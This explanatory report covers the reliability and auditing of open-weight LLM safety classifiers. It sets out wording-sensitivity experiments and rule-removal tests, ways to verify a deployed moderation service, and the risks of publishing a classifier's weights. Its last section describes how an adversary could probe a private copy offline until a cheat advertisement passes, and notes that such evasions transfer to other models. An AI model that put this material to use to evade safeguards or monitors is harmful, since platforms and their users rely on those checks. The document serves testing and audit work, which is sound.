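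Three annotators checked whether each rewrite preserved the obligation's strength, scope, and exceptions, who has to justify the conduct, the default in uncertain cases, and how serious conduct must be to count as unsafe. A rewrite passed only if all three annotators agreed on all six points. About 97% passed the first time, and the model rewrote the others until they passed.

This check is demanding, but some rewrites may still have changed the meaning slightly. One published example of a synonym rewrite replaces "verified authorization" with "confirmed consent". These differ in meaning, because an employer can authorise a disclosure that the person concerned has not consented to.

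To separate the effect of wording from ordinary variation between identical runs, Weng and colleagues ran the original policy three times on each record and subtracted that variation:

excess flip rate = share of verdicts that change after rewording − share that change between identical runs

Suppose the forum runs its policy three times on 200 posts. Each post gives three pairs of runs to compare, or 600 in total, and the verdicts differ in 24 (4%). The forum then rewords the policy, and 18 of the 200 verdicts change (9%). The excess flip rate is the difference, 5 percentage points. Without the subtraction, the forum would attribute to the new wording almost twice as many changes as it probably caused.

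The table gives the excess flip rate for each kind of rewrite. The last column gives the share of verdicts that changed when the policy went from strict to lenient, with nothing subtracted.

| Judge | Ordinary variation | Grammar | Synonyms | Moved exceptions | All three | Strict to lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 1.3% | −0.6% | 2.7% | 1.1% | 61.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.5% | 1.1% | 6.4% | 3.6% | 32.0% |
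| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 1.2% | 0.6% | 9.1% | 3.5% | 70.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 10.4% | 5.8% | 6.6% | 7.6% | 35.0% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 6.3% | 0.0% | −1.5% | −0.8% | −0.8% | 59.0% |

Weng and colleagues' headline result is that equivalent rewrites of a policy flipped up to 9.1% of verdicts above ordinary variation. That figure is for DeepSeek when the rewrites moved the policy's exceptions, and its confidence interval runs from about 3% to 15%. Their table has a higher figure, 10.4% for Gemini after changes in grammar. Gemini also often returned output that the software couldn't parse. Counting every such failure after a rewrite as a flip would raise Gemini's overall flip rate from 7.6% to 26.6%.

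One case shows how the effect of rewording a policy can look like a considered judgment. An agent had republished material from a public-health website, and both human labels were "safe". DeepSeek returned "safe" in all three runs under the original policy. It returned "safe" again after the policy's grammar was changed, and described the agent's work as harmless retrieval of public information. After the policy was rewritten with synonyms, it returned "unsafe", and its explanation was that the agent hadn't checked whether it could reuse copyrighted text. A moderator who saw only one of these explanations would probably accept it.

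Weng and colleagues also report that 18% to 43% of all flips, depending on the judge, occurred on clear records under equivalent rewrites, and they call these flips unreasonable. These percentages are shares of the flips, not of all verdicts. They treat the range as an upper bound because some of the rewrites move an exception to the front, which may give it more emphasis. Without those rewrites, the range is 15% to 34%.

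Even the lower range is hard to interpret. The experiment used five kinds of rewrite, two of which shift the meaning slightly. If flips had been spread evenly across all five kinds and all the ASSEBench records, between 30% and 45% would have fallen in the "unreasonable" category anyway, because it covers so many of the comparisons. The excess flip rate on clear records is better evidence. Counting only parseable output, it was between 2.7% and 6.5% for the four smaller judges and statistically significant for each. The wording therefore affected some easy cases, though not many.

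GPT-5.6-sol, the largest judge, showed no excess flips at all. Either greater capability helps or this one model happens to be steady.

### Changing the strictness

For this test, the strict policy used words such as "any" and "no exceptions", and included an instruction to choose "unsafe" when in doubt. The lenient policy covered the same conduct but required clear and significant harm, and included an instruction to lean towards "safe". Switching from the strict policy to the lenient one changed between 32% and 71% of verdicts for each of the four smaller judges. Of the 398 changes, 397 were from "unsafe" to "safe", so the verdicts plainly depended on some of the policy's content.

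Weng and colleagues' figures don't support their conclusion that the judges respond about as strongly to meaningless edits as to meaningful ones. The strictness change flipped several times as many verdicts as any equivalent rewrite. The judges handled a small change in force less well. Weakening "must not" to "should avoid" produced excess flip rates between −2.5% and 6.1%, about the same as the equivalent rewrites. Much of the large response to the strictness change may have come from its explicit instruction about what to do when in doubt.

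A judge can also move in the right direction but change too many verdicts. On clear records, where the human labels were the same under both standards, the switch changed 30% to 68% of verdicts. Some of these changes may have been correct, because the benchmark's standards and the experiment's policies were not identical. But a judge that reverses more than half of the clear cases is probably too sensitive to the switch. Before running the test, a developer should therefore decide which posts ought to get a different verdict.

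The size of an edit to a policy's wording doesn't reliably show how many verdicts should change. The September *AdaGuard* paper gives the example of an agent that tries to use a tool and fails. This violates a rule against attempting the operation but not a rule against completing it.

### The Judge Card

Weng and colleagues propose that anyone who publishes a judge's results should also publish a Judge Card. The card records:

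- the model, its version and the date of the test
- the policy, its strict and lenient variants, and the cases used
- the settings, the output format, and what the software does when it can't parse a verdict
- the ordinary variation and the number of identical runs behind it
- the excess flip rate for each kind of rewrite, with confidence intervals
- the number and direction of changes from strict to lenient
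- the share of flips classed as unreasonable
- the number of outputs that the software couldn't parse

A safety classifier's developer could publish the same card. The card would have to name the policy, because a judge that is steady under one policy may not be under another. When Weng and colleagues repeated the experiment with a differently structured policy, GPT-5.4-mini's excess flip rate rose from 1.1%, the lowest of the four smaller judges, to 6.1%, the highest, while Claude Haiku's fell from 3.6% to 0.5%.

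The collection date matters for models that a company serves through its own interface. Gemini's excess flip rate after grammar changes fell from 10.4% to 2.1% in a later collection with the same method. Weng and colleagues warn that providers may have updated the models in between.

The card also has a summary score from 0 to 1:

score = 1 − 5 × (0.4 × excess flip rate + 0.3 × share of strict-to-lenient changes in the wrong direction + 0.3 × share of unreasonable flips)

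Any result below 0 counts as 0, and so does a negative excess flip rate. GPT-5.6-sol had no excess flips and no changes in the wrong direction, but 31% of its flips were classed as unreasonable. That share alone lowered its score to 0.54, which the card labels "fragile", and it isn't corrected for ordinary variation. Rewording the policy changed this model's verdicts no more often than rerunning the same policy did, so those flips may be noise, and the separate entries are more useful than the score.

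### Removing and reordering rules

The rule-removal test is the most direct check for whether a classifier judges from habit instead of following the policy. *LPG* reports results for two open models, DynaGuard-8B, a classifier that reads custom policies, and Qwen3-4B, a small general-purpose model from Alibaba, with and without written reasoning. The researchers took content that broke the policy and deleted only the rules it broke, so the correct verdict for every item became "safe".

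When no listed rule banned the content, DynaGuard changed its verdict to "safe" in 36% of cases, Qwen3-4B in 64%, and Qwen3-4B with reasoning in 82%. DynaGuard therefore seems to have kept flagging most of this content. The policy still affected its verdicts, because all three models called nearly everything safe when the researchers deleted the whole policy. Being given a list of rules seems to have prompted DynaGuard to look for violations, but the particular rules seem to have mattered less.

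If the 64% for Qwen3-4B without reasoning includes content that the model had never flagged, some of it reflects a tendency to call everything safe. The model flagged few violations even with the full policy, where its F1 was only 26.9%. A fairer rate would count only content that the model flagged before the deletion.

The same researchers shuffled the order of the rules on another benchmark, GuardSet-X. "Consistency" in the table is the share of verdicts that stayed the same across orderings.

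| Model | Accuracy, original order | Accuracy, shuffled | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| DynaGuard-8B | 81.7% | 74.2% | 86.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 75.6% | 72.8% | 79.6% |
| Qwen3-4B with reasoning | 77.3% | 77.7% | 89.1% |
| GuardReasoner-3B | 60.7% | 67.1% | 65.7% |

DynaGuard's accuracy fell by 7.4 percentage points. GuardReasoner's rose by more than 6 points, but its verdicts were the least consistent, so a developer should count changed verdicts as well as measure accuracy. These figures include ordinary variation, which may be considerable for GuardReasoner.

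The paper was written to present LPG-4B, a competing classifier built because of these weaknesses. Sadhu and colleagues later ran a similar test on LPG-4B. They were also presenting their own detector, but they report that it failed to use the rules too.

LPG-4B flagged 182 of 200 violating cases. Removing the violated rule changed only 44.5% of those verdicts to "safe", and replacing it with a rule that permitted the conduct changed 7.1%. Shuffling the rules left 92.5% of verdicts unchanged. In the conditions where the violated rule was present, LPG-4B cited the rule's correct position on the list 91% to 95% of the time. It could evidently find the relevant rule, but its verdict hardly depended on what the rule required.

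The cases came from a test designed to make guessing from the content useless. In one example, a rule lets a bank apply simplified checks to dormant retail accounts below $1,000 and dormant institutional accounts below $5,000. The other version swaps the limits. The bank has applied simplified checks to an account holding $2,500.

| Account | Retail limit $1,000, institutional limit $5,000 | Retail limit $5,000, institutional limit $1,000 |
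|---|---|---|
| Retail, $2,500 | Violation | Allowed |
| Institutional, $2,500 | Allowed | Violation |

Each set pairs two rules with two accounts, making four cases. Each rule and each account appears once with each answer, so a classifier has to use both to get all four cases right. One that always answers "violation" gets only two right. LPG-4B got all four right in 1% of the 200 sets. Llama-3.1-8B, a general-purpose model, did so in none of the sets when it had to answer in a single token, but in about three-quarters of a sample of 40 sets when it could reason first.

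Qwen3-4B's improvement with reasoning is further evidence that written reasoning may help a classifier follow a policy, even where it adds little to accuracy on familiar kinds of harm. None of these experiments included gpt-oss-safeguard, so its users have to run the tests themselves.

### A test to run before each policy change

The forum can combine these tests into a routine that takes a little over 2,000 classifier runs:

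1. Choose about 200 posts, including clear violations of each rule, clearly allowed posts and posts that the labellers disputed. By Weng and colleagues' calculation, 185 cases give an 80% chance of detecting an excess flip rate of 5 percentage points when ordinary variation is 5%. Detecting 3 points takes 477.
2. Run the current policy three times with the same model and settings, and measure the ordinary variation.
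3. Write three equivalent versions of the policy, one with different grammar, one with synonyms and one with the exceptions moved. Ask moderators who didn't write them to check the six points that the annotators used. Run each version once, along with one that only reorders the rules.
4. Write a stricter and a more lenient version of one rule. List the posts that should change, then run both.
5. Take the posts that break exactly one rule and that the classifier flagged. Remove that rule and run them again, then replace it with a rule that permits the conduct. As a control, restore the rule and remove an unrelated one instead.
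6. Run the proposed new policy on all the posts, and compare the changes with a list of expected changes written beforehand.

To remove rule C1, the forum has to delete the rule and also edit the definition of helping players cheat and any matching examples. Otherwise the definition would still mention sellers of cheats, and a classifier that kept flagging requests about them might be reading the policy correctly. The forum should also add a line to every version of the policy stating that anything the rules don't cover is allowed, because the current policy has no such default.

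Reordering needs a similar check. It preserves the meaning only if order carries no priority, which the forum's separate line on precedence should ensure.

Metadata can also affect verdicts. When Weng and colleagues added version numbers and review notes to their policy, 2.5% to 10.5% of verdicts changed, mostly from "safe" to "unsafe". Some of this was ordinary variation. The forum can avoid the problem by keeping the version number in the decision record and out of the prompt.

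The pattern of failures suggests what to do next.

| Result | Likely explanation | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Identical runs differ as often as reworded ones | Ordinary variation | Take a majority of several runs, or send unstable posts to a moderator |
| Rewording changes verdicts, but the other tests go as expected | The classifier reads the policy but is sensitive to its form | Keep the wording that best matches the reference labels, and retest after every edit |
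| Only reordering changes verdicts | The position of a rule affects its weight | Fix the order, or judge one rule at a time |
| Rewording, strictness and removal all change nothing | The classifier judges from habit | Try higher reasoning effort or another classifier, since editing the policy won't help |
| Strictness works, but removal doesn't | The classifier responds to the general tone or default more than to individual rules | Judge one rule at a time |
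| Removal works, but a permissive replacement doesn't | The classifier matches topics without reading what the rule requires | Add examples of permitted posts, and have moderators review this topic until a retest succeeds |
| Removing an unrelated rule changes as many verdicts as removing the broken one | The classifier reacts to the length or layout of the policy | Don't count the removal test as a pass |

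These explanations are tentative. If removing a rule doesn't change a post's verdict, the post may break another rule that the labellers missed, so someone should read a few of these posts before concluding that the classifier is at fault.

A second classifier can help with sensitivity to wording. In Weng and colleagues' experiment, different judges mostly changed their verdicts on different records. If three classifiers each wrongly changed their verdicts on 5% of posts, independently, a majority vote would wrongly change on less than 1%, but it would not help if all three had learned to respond to wording in the same way.

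A developer who can retrain the classifier may be able to correct its habit of flagging content that the policy allows. *SingGuard* describes training on the same content under different policies, including single rules, reworded rules and rules with new exemptions, and relabelling the content for each policy. LPG-4B's training also varied and shuffled the list of rules, but whenever the content was unsafe, the list included the rule it broke. The model could therefore learn that such content is always a violation, which may be why it performed well when rules were reordered but badly when they were removed. If the forum tries retraining, the training data should include examples in which a familiar kind of violation is allowed.

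## Auditing a deployed service whose classifier is published

Suppose the gaming forum announces that it moderates posts with gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, and a players' group hires an auditor to check. The announcement combines three claims:

- Behaviour: the published model gives certain verdicts under a certain policy.
- Identity: the forum runs that model, with that policy, on its live posts.
- Action: the forum removes, keeps or reviews posts according to the verdicts.

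The auditor can download the weights and test the model's behaviour, but can't tell from the weights what runs on the forum's servers or what the forum does with a post after classifying it. The auditor needs evidence from the forum to check either.

### What can differ in deployment

| Difference | Example | What the auditor needs |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | The forum retrains the model on its moderators' past decisions | The retrained weights |
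| Numerical compression | The forum stores the parameters with fewer bits to save memory | The compressed file |
| Private policy | The forum's prompt has an exception that the public rules omit | The exact policy text behind each decision |
| Settings and thresholds | The forum lowers the reasoning effort at busy times | A log of the settings |
| Fast filter | A small classifier chooses which posts the published model sees | The filter, and a sample of the posts it held back |
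| Human overrides | A moderator restores posts that the classifier flagged | A log of what happened to each post |

*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) describes other substitutions that a customer can't see, such as sending requests to a cheaper model under heavy load or reusing a stored answer to a similar request.

Some differences are accidental. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) mentions a bug at Anthropic that degraded its models' answers for weeks before anyone found it. The paper also cites an evaluation of companies serving the open-weight model Kimi K2, in which some companies' versions matched the reference version only 61% to 72% of the time on a rough measure of tool use.

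The fast filter can matter more than the published model. If the filter forwards 95% of violations and the model catches 90% of those it receives, the system catches 85.5% of all violations. If the filter forwards only 60%, the system catches 54%. An auditor who tests only the published model would measure 90% in both cases.

### Why the release does not open ChatGPT to audit

OpenAI's products use an internal tool, Safety Reasoner, rather than gpt-oss-safeguard. The gpt-oss-safeguard release did not include Safety Reasoner's weights, the production policies it applies, or the small classifiers that choose some of what it reviews. OpenAI says Safety Reasoner sorts outputs into a detailed taxonomy to decide how best to respond, so the outcome may be something other than allowing or blocking a message.

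An auditor who runs gpt-oss-safeguard on a message that ChatGPT blocked learns how a related model judges the message under a policy the auditor wrote, but cannot use the result to confirm or refute OpenAI's decision.

### Testing from outside

Without the operator's help, an auditor can only send content and observe how the service responds. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) notes that many verification methods assume privileged access, but outside auditors usually see a fixed interface and have no control over prompts, sampling or internal logs.

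In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested how much such an auditor could learn about hosted chatbots. They trained text classifiers to distinguish the output of four models from that of their compressed versions. Accuracy stayed between about 49% and 52%, no better than guessing, although classifiers in earlier work had distinguished entirely different models about 98% of the time. A statistical comparison of outputs also did no better than chance when the provider sent only 20% of requests to the compressed model.

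Requiring a service's outputs to match a local copy's exactly also fails, because honest services would not pass. Cai and colleagues sent 100 queries to commercial services and to local copies of the same models, with random sampling turned off, and the outputs never matched exactly. Log probabilities, which reflect the probability the model assigned to each word, gave a stronger signal, but few services provide them in full.

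A moderation service reveals even less, because the auditor sees only whether a post stays up. The auditor can still use the published weights to choose test posts, by running the model and some likely substitutes on a large collection and submitting the posts on which they disagree. If the service's decisions consistently match a substitute's, the auditor has reason to investigate, but a private exception in the policy or a moderator's override could produce the same pattern.

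### File hashes

A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and changing even one bit of the file changes the code. The forum can publish the hash of its model file, and the auditor can compare it with the hash of OpenAI's download, which takes almost no effort. A match shows that the forum has the same file, but not that its servers use it.

An auditor cannot verify a compressed classifier by comparing its hash with that of the published weights, because the hashes differ even if the forum compressed those weights honestly. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) reports that for many common formats, an auditor who repeats the compression does not get exactly the same file, partly because machines round numbers differently. In its tests, someone could have altered up to about 0.2% of the weights and hidden the change within ordinary variation between machines. The forum can avoid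 the problem by publishing the compressed file, so that auditors can test it directly.

Safety classifiers can be hashed like any other file, but no published audit appears to have used hashes to match a live moderation service to a released classifier.

### Replaying sampled decisions

In a replay, the auditor reruns a stored decision on a trusted copy of the model and checks whether that model would have produced the recorded output. Song points out that this fails for closed chatbots because customers have neither the weights nor the hidden prompt. With a published classifier, the auditor already has the weights and needs only the forum's records.

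The main difficulty is that honest reruns can differ. Karvonen and colleagues cite a test in which one model, given the same input 1,000 times with random sampling turned off, produced 80 different outputs. Their method, Token-DiFR, therefore measures how far the recorded output departs from the expected one. For the forum, it could work like this:

1. The forum stores a full decision record for each post, including the random seed that the model used to choose its words. Each day it publishes a hash of all the records, so that it can't change them later without detection.
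2. The auditor picks records at random, and the forum hands them over in confidence.
3. The auditor feeds the policy, the post and the recorded output into the published model in a single pass. This is several times faster than generating the text again.
4. For each token, the auditor calculates how strongly the trusted copy preferred a different one.

The score for each token is:

score = (L₁ + T × g₁) − (L₂ + T × g₂)

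L₁ is the trusted copy's raw score for the token it would choose, and L₂ is its raw score for the token in the record. T is the temperature, which sets how much randomness the model uses, and g₁ and g₂ are the random amounts that the shared seed produces for the two tokens. If the tokens are the same, the score is 0. Suppose the trusted copy's totals are 6.20 for a verdict of 1 and 6.18 for a verdict of 0, and the record contains 0. The score is the difference, 0.02, which rounding could easily explain. If the total for 0 were 2.20, the score would be 4, and the auditor should investigate.

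Karvonen and colleagues found that more than 98% of tokens matched exactly when the provider followed the specification. Averaging the scores over 300 tokens was enough to detect 4-bit compression almost perfectly. A small change in temperature was harder to detect in Qwen3-30B-A3B, which, like gpt-oss-safeguard, activates only some of its parameters for each token.

The average over all tokens can hide a change to the verdict, which is the most important token. If the forum ran the correct model but changed the verdict from 1 to 0 whenever a sponsor posted, all the other tokens in a 300-token record would still match. The auditor should therefore also score the verdicts separately. If a fast filter returns only one token per post, each record provides little evidence, so the auditor would have to combine hundreds of decisions.

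The method requires no extra computation from the provider, though the forum would have to store the records. But replay can't show that a record was the real basis for a decision. The forum could decide with one model and run the published one alongside it to produce records for the auditor. Karvonen and colleagues tested general-purpose models, including some served by outside companies, but no one appears to have published a replay of a safety classifier's live decisions.

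### Hardware attestation

Remote attestation relies on processors that can run a program in a protected area of memory that the machine's operator can't read or alter. When the program loads, the hardware calculates a hash of it, called a measurement, and can sign a statement containing that measurement. The auditor calculates the expected measurement from the program's public code and compares it with the signed one. The program can also add a hash of its input and output to the signed statement, which ties a particular decision to that program.

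*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) seems to report the only published test of this on a safety classifier. The researchers ran an AI agent in a protected area on Amazon's cloud and used Llama Guard 3 to check its inputs and replies. Verification caught every simulated attack, including all 10 attempts to alter the code that applies the classifier and all 100 attempts to alter a reply.

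Responses took 25% to 38% longer, and each signed statement took about a tenth of a second to produce. The server cost 19.2 cents an hour instead of 1.04 cents, mainly because the protected area needs enough memory for the whole software environment. That is about $140 a month instead of $8, which even a small forum could probably afford.

However, the protected program called Llama Guard through an outside company's interface, so the attestation covered the code that made the call but not the weights that produced the decision. To cover the weights too, the operator would have to run the model on hardware with the same protection. Cai and colleagues tested this with an 8-billion-parameter model on an H100 and found that throughput fell by about 15% with one request at a time and by less than 3% with 64 at once.

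Attestation can also provide some evidence about what a service does with its classifier's decisions. In Jin and colleagues' design, every reply passes through the measured program, so the agent should not be able to skip the check. The forum could likewise include the code that removes posts in its measured program, though attestation would not cover moderators' later overrides.

An attested classifier can still be wrong. Llama Guard detected only 54% of the unsafe content in this experiment, and Jin and colleagues warn developers not to advertise the method as proof of safety.

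The auditor must also trust the hardware. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) explains that the strength of the evidence depends on how the manufacturer built the protection, whether the expected measurements are up to date, and how much the auditor trusts the manufacturer's signing system. According to *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, a blog post by the IT company noze, NVIDIA excludes sophisticated physical attacks from the protection it promises on the H100.

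If the forum has fine-tuned the classifier and doesn't want to release the new weights, attestation can also help an auditor check how the classifier behaves. *Attestable Audits* (2025) describes running safety benchmarks inside protected hardware, which ties the results to the exact model tested. The auditor could then check that the live service runs that same model.

### Cryptographic proof of inference

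A cryptographic proof removes the need to trust the hardware manufacturer. The operator publishes a commitment to the weights, a short code that ties the operator to them. For a given decision, the operator then produces the proof, a file showing that those weights turned a particular input into a particular output. Anyone with the commitment can check the proof without running the model.

Producing the proof takes much more computation than running the model, but the amount needed has fallen quickly. Two of the measurements in the table come from the systems' developers. Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues (2026), several of whom work for the company Lagrange Labs, reported one in *DeepProve*, and Solberg (2026) reported the other in *Sable*. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports measurements of an older system, zkLLM, and Song gives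 a figure for Anthropic's FlashProve.

| System | Model | Cost of producing a proof |
|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama-2-7B | 388 seconds for one inference |
| DeepProve | Gemma 3 | One minute for about 86 tokens |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick | About 71 to 93 times as long as the model takes to read the input |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens, or 41 to 50 times as long as running the model |

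The models and hardware differ, so the rows don't form a ranking. Solberg puts the cost of a 4,096-token proof at 6.4 cents. At that price, proving 1,000 sampled decisions of this length would cost $64, and a million would cost $64,000. A platform could afford to prove a random sample, but probably not every decision.

All four systems produce proofs for a version of the model that uses whole-number arithmetic, because ordinary floating-point results vary between machines. In a text-prediction test, Sable's version chose the same most likely token as the original 86.3% of the time. The forum would have to use the whole-number version on live posts and test its accuracy separately. Sable's proofs leak some information about the calculation, so Solberg intends them for auditors of open-weight models.

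*Towards Verifiable AI* also proposes a method that requires much less computation. The operator commits to the whole calculation in 5.8 milliseconds and then reveals only the values along a path through the network. Checking one path should give less certainty than checking the whole calculation.

FlashProve-Next, by the independent researcher Song, checks random parts of the ordinary floating-point calculation without revealing the hidden prompt. This could suit a forum that wants to prove it applied a fixed policy without publishing that policy. But at the default settings, a provider could replace almost half of the tokens in every response and still pass. That is far too loose for a classifier, because changing one token can reverse its verdict. The first version also leaves out external classifiers, so a proof for a chatbot's reply would not show that a classifier had screened it.

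The models in these tests were general-purpose, and nobody appears to have published such a proof for a safety classifier's live decisions. For most audits of an open-weight classifier, replay is the better first choice because it takes much less computation and the auditor already has the weights. Proof makes more sense when the public must be able to check decisions without seeing the operator's records.

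### From verdict to action

The auditor also has to check what happened to the posts for which the classifier returned 1, and whether it returned 1 for the posts the forum removed. Suppose the classifier returned 1 for 500 posts last month. The forum removed 430 of them, a moderator chose to keep 45, and nothing in the log accounts for the other 25. The forum also removed 40 posts for which the classifier had not returned 1.

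The auditor should look into both the 25 flagged posts that the forum took no action on and the 40 posts it removed without a flag. A software fault may explain the 25, and user reports may explain the 40. The auditor has to check both flagged and removed posts, because either set alone would miss one of these groups. A high rate of overrides isn't necessarily a fault, since moderators may be correcting the classifier's mistakes, but the forum then can't accurately claim that the classifier decides which posts are removed.

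### What the EU's database has taught auditors

Auditors already have some experience using published decisions to check platforms. Article 17 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online platforms, requires platforms to provide a statement of reasons when they remove or restrict content. The statement must identify the law or rule the platform relied on and explain why it applies. Article 24(5) requires platforms to send these statements to the European Commission's public DSA Transparency Database.

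*The DSA Transparency Database* (Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci, 2023) analyses all 353.12 million statements that eight large social-media platforms submitted to the database in its first 100 days, from 25 September 2023 to 2 January 2024, and compares them with the platforms' own transparency reports. The table shows what the platforms reported about automation in each source.

| Platform | Transparency report | Database |
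|---|---|---|
| X | Automated means behind 36.5% of actions on content and 74.3% of actions on accounts | No automated detection or decisions |
| TikTok | 45% of removals automatic, excluding advertisements | 95% automatic |
| Facebook | 94% of removals automatic | No fully automated decisions |
| Instagram | 98% of removals automatic | No fully automated decisions |

The periods overlap only partly, but that can't explain gaps this large. X also reported 2.05 million actions over 54 days but submitted only 466,400 statements in the 100-day study period. In the database, it classed 99.8% of the content as synthetic media and dated every decision to the day the content appeared, while reporting that it used no automation. Trujillo and colleagues consider this very implausible.

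Other mismatches may come from unclear definitions. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, labelled most of its decisions "partially automated", perhaps because people check the system's accuracy. Trujillo and colleagues disagree with that label when no person takes part in the decision itself. Snapchat attributed a few hundred statements to "trusted flaggers", an official EU status, before the EU had appointed any, probably because it confused them with its own programme of the same name. A forum that publishes its decisions should therefore define terms such as "automated" before anyone counts the decisions.

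Two other studies used different samples of the same database. *Content Moderation on Social Media in the EU* (2023) covered the first 60 days and found that most moderation was automated, with X the main exception. Trujillo and colleagues point out that more than 60% of the study's data came from TikTok, so its statistical model of automation may largely reflect TikTok's practices. *Automated Transparency* (2024) analysed 131 million statements from social media, shopping sites and app stores. According to Trujillo and colleagues' summary, it concluded that relying on self-reported data limits transparency and that the Commission needs other ways to check platforms.

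The stated reasons often lack detail as well. The law requires them to be as precise and specific as reasonably possible, but *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (2026) notes that no benchmark defines this standard. It also notes that most statements only cite a breach of the platform's terms. In Trujillo and colleagues' study, about 83% of YouTube's statements had a keyword for the type of violation, but the keyword was always "other". YouTube explained that it had not finished matching its own categories to the database's.

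### Errors that published decisions cannot reveal

The database covers only actions that platforms took. If a classifier misses a violation and nobody else reports it, the platform has no decision to explain and submits no statement. The platform in the base-rate example flagged 28,800 messages, caught 9,000 violations and missed 1,000. If it had missed 50,000, its recall would have been about 15% instead of 90%. If it acted on every flag, it would submit 28,800 statements in both cases.

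The database includes wrongful removals, but readers usually can't identify them because a statement describes the decision without reproducing the post. *Record Sufficiency* (2026), which examined 25 real statements from 25 platforms, notes that the database has to exclude personal data. Without the post, an auditor can't run it through a published classifier or ask an expert to label it.

The statements also can't show which classifier made a decision. They record whether detection was automated and whether the decision was fully, partly or not automated, but these entries would be the same for gpt-oss-safeguard, a compressed copy of it or a list of banned words.

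*Content Moderation on Social Media in the EU* explains that platforms must also give the error rate of their automated moderation in their transparency reports. The error rate helps only if the report states which posts it covers. Article 40 allows approved researchers to request data from the largest platforms, but Trujillo and colleagues cite investigations that found widespread obstacles to getting it.

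### How much access an auditor needs

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) distinguishes reasonable assurance, a high level of confidence, from the weaker limited assurance. Reasonable assurance requires a minimum level of access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) suggests that higher levels of assurance will probably require access to weights and internal activations, or the ability to modify the model. It also recommends giving auditors non-public records such as incident reports and decision logs.

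With an open-weight release, anyone can inspect and modify the model while the operator's records stay private, which reverses the usual order of access. The table shows what the forum's auditor could check with each further kind of access.

| Access | What the auditor can check |
|---|---|
| Published weights | The model's behaviour under policies the auditor writes |
| The forum's exact policy and settings | The model's behaviour under the forum's rules |
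| Permission to submit test posts | What the whole system does with those posts, but not which part decided |
| A random sample of full decision records | Whether the records fit the published model |
| Moderation logs and interviews with staff | Whether verdicts lead to the stated actions, and why people override them |
| A random sample of all posts, including those the filter held back | How many violations the whole system misses |

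If the forum can give its auditor only one kind of private data, decision records are better for checking which model it runs. A random sample of all posts, with a note of what happened to each one, is better for checking how well the forum enforces its rules, whichever model it uses. Attestation or cryptographic proof would strengthen the evidence about which model ran, but neither can replace the sample of posts.

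## Judging what publication gives an adversary

Anyone can download an open-weight classifier, so the people whose posts it should catch can test it as thoroughly as an auditor can. On the gaming forum, one of these people might sell aimbots. The release gives this seller some help, but how much depends on what the seller could already do and what else the forum uses to find cheats.

### What changes with a private copy

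Without the weights, the seller can learn about the classifier only by posting on the forum, where moderators can see each attempt and ban the account. Having the weights lets the seller run a private copy and make as many attempts as their computer can handle, without anyone else seeing them.

Suppose one in every 100 versions of the seller's advertisement gets past the classifier, and the forum bans an account after three removals. The seller has about a 3% chance of getting an advertisement through in three posts, but testing 300 versions privately raises the chance of finding one that passes to about 95%. The seller can get round a ban by opening new accounts, but each takes time to set up and gives the forum another chance to notice a pattern.

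A company that serves a classifier through its own interface can limit requests and suspend a customer who seems to be looking for gaps in it, but OpenAI can't do either to someone running a downloaded copy.

The seller also learns more from each attempt. On the forum, the seller sees only whether a post stays up, but a private copy returns the reasoning trace and, with suitable software, the probabilities behind the verdict. The trace can mislead the seller or a moderator if it doesn't reflect what drove the verdict. The probabilities may be less informative than the seller hopes, because a classifier that has finished its trace can put nearly all the probability on one verdict, as Na found with GuardReasoner.

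One factor in the model from Swire's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (2004) is how much an attacker learns from each attack, according to *Swire on Disclosure* (Shostack + Friends Blog, 2004). The model rates its factors only as high or low. For the forum's classifier, publication moves this factor from low to high.

Attacks the seller finds may also work on related systems. Nolan (2025) reported in the Fortune article *OpenAI's new safety tools are designed to make AI models harder to jailbreak* that attacks developed on open models sometimes work on proprietary ones too. (To jailbreak a model is to get it to break its own rules.) Researchers have speculated that this happens because large language models encode language in similar ways. OpenAI's internal Safety Reasoner is an obvious candidate for such attacks, since gpt-oss-safeguard implements the same approach, but OpenAI's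 technical report has no measurements of whether attacks on one work on the other.

A private copy only approximates the live system, which may also have a private policy, a fast filter and human moderators. If half the versions that pass the private copy also pass the live system, a seller who posts one of them has a 1 in 2 chance of getting it through, compared with 1 in 100 for an untested version. If only 1 in 50 passes, the seller has gained very little from the private trials.

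### Three views of the release

Nolan interviewed three researchers a week after OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard. David Krueger, a professor at the AI institute Mila, said the release "can help attackers as well as defenders" and would make it easier to develop ways around classifiers and similar safeguards. Vasilios Mavroudis of the Alan Turing Institute accepted that sharing a defence may cause some pain in the short term, but expected that in the long term it would produce defences that are hard to circumvent.

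Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative agreed that the release gives people who want to bypass classifiers a chance to learn how, but argued that determined attackers will probably succeed anyway. His group had recently stumbled on a method that got past all the major developers' safeguards about 95% of the time. He therefore thinks it is useful to give developers a tool that works against less determined people.

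Krueger and Trager can both be right, because their remarks apply to different comparisons. Krueger's concern matters most to a platform that could have had an equally good classifier and kept it secret, while Trager's argument is strongest for a platform that would otherwise have had no classifier. The invented figures below show how many cheat advertisements the forum would catch in a month.

| Sellers | Advertisements | Caught, secret classifier | Caught, same classifier published | Caught, no classifier |
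|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make no effort to avoid detection | 900 | 810 | 810 | 0 |
| Can find a way past only with the weights | 90 | 81 | 27 | 0 |
| Can find a way past without the weights | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 891 | 837 | 0 |

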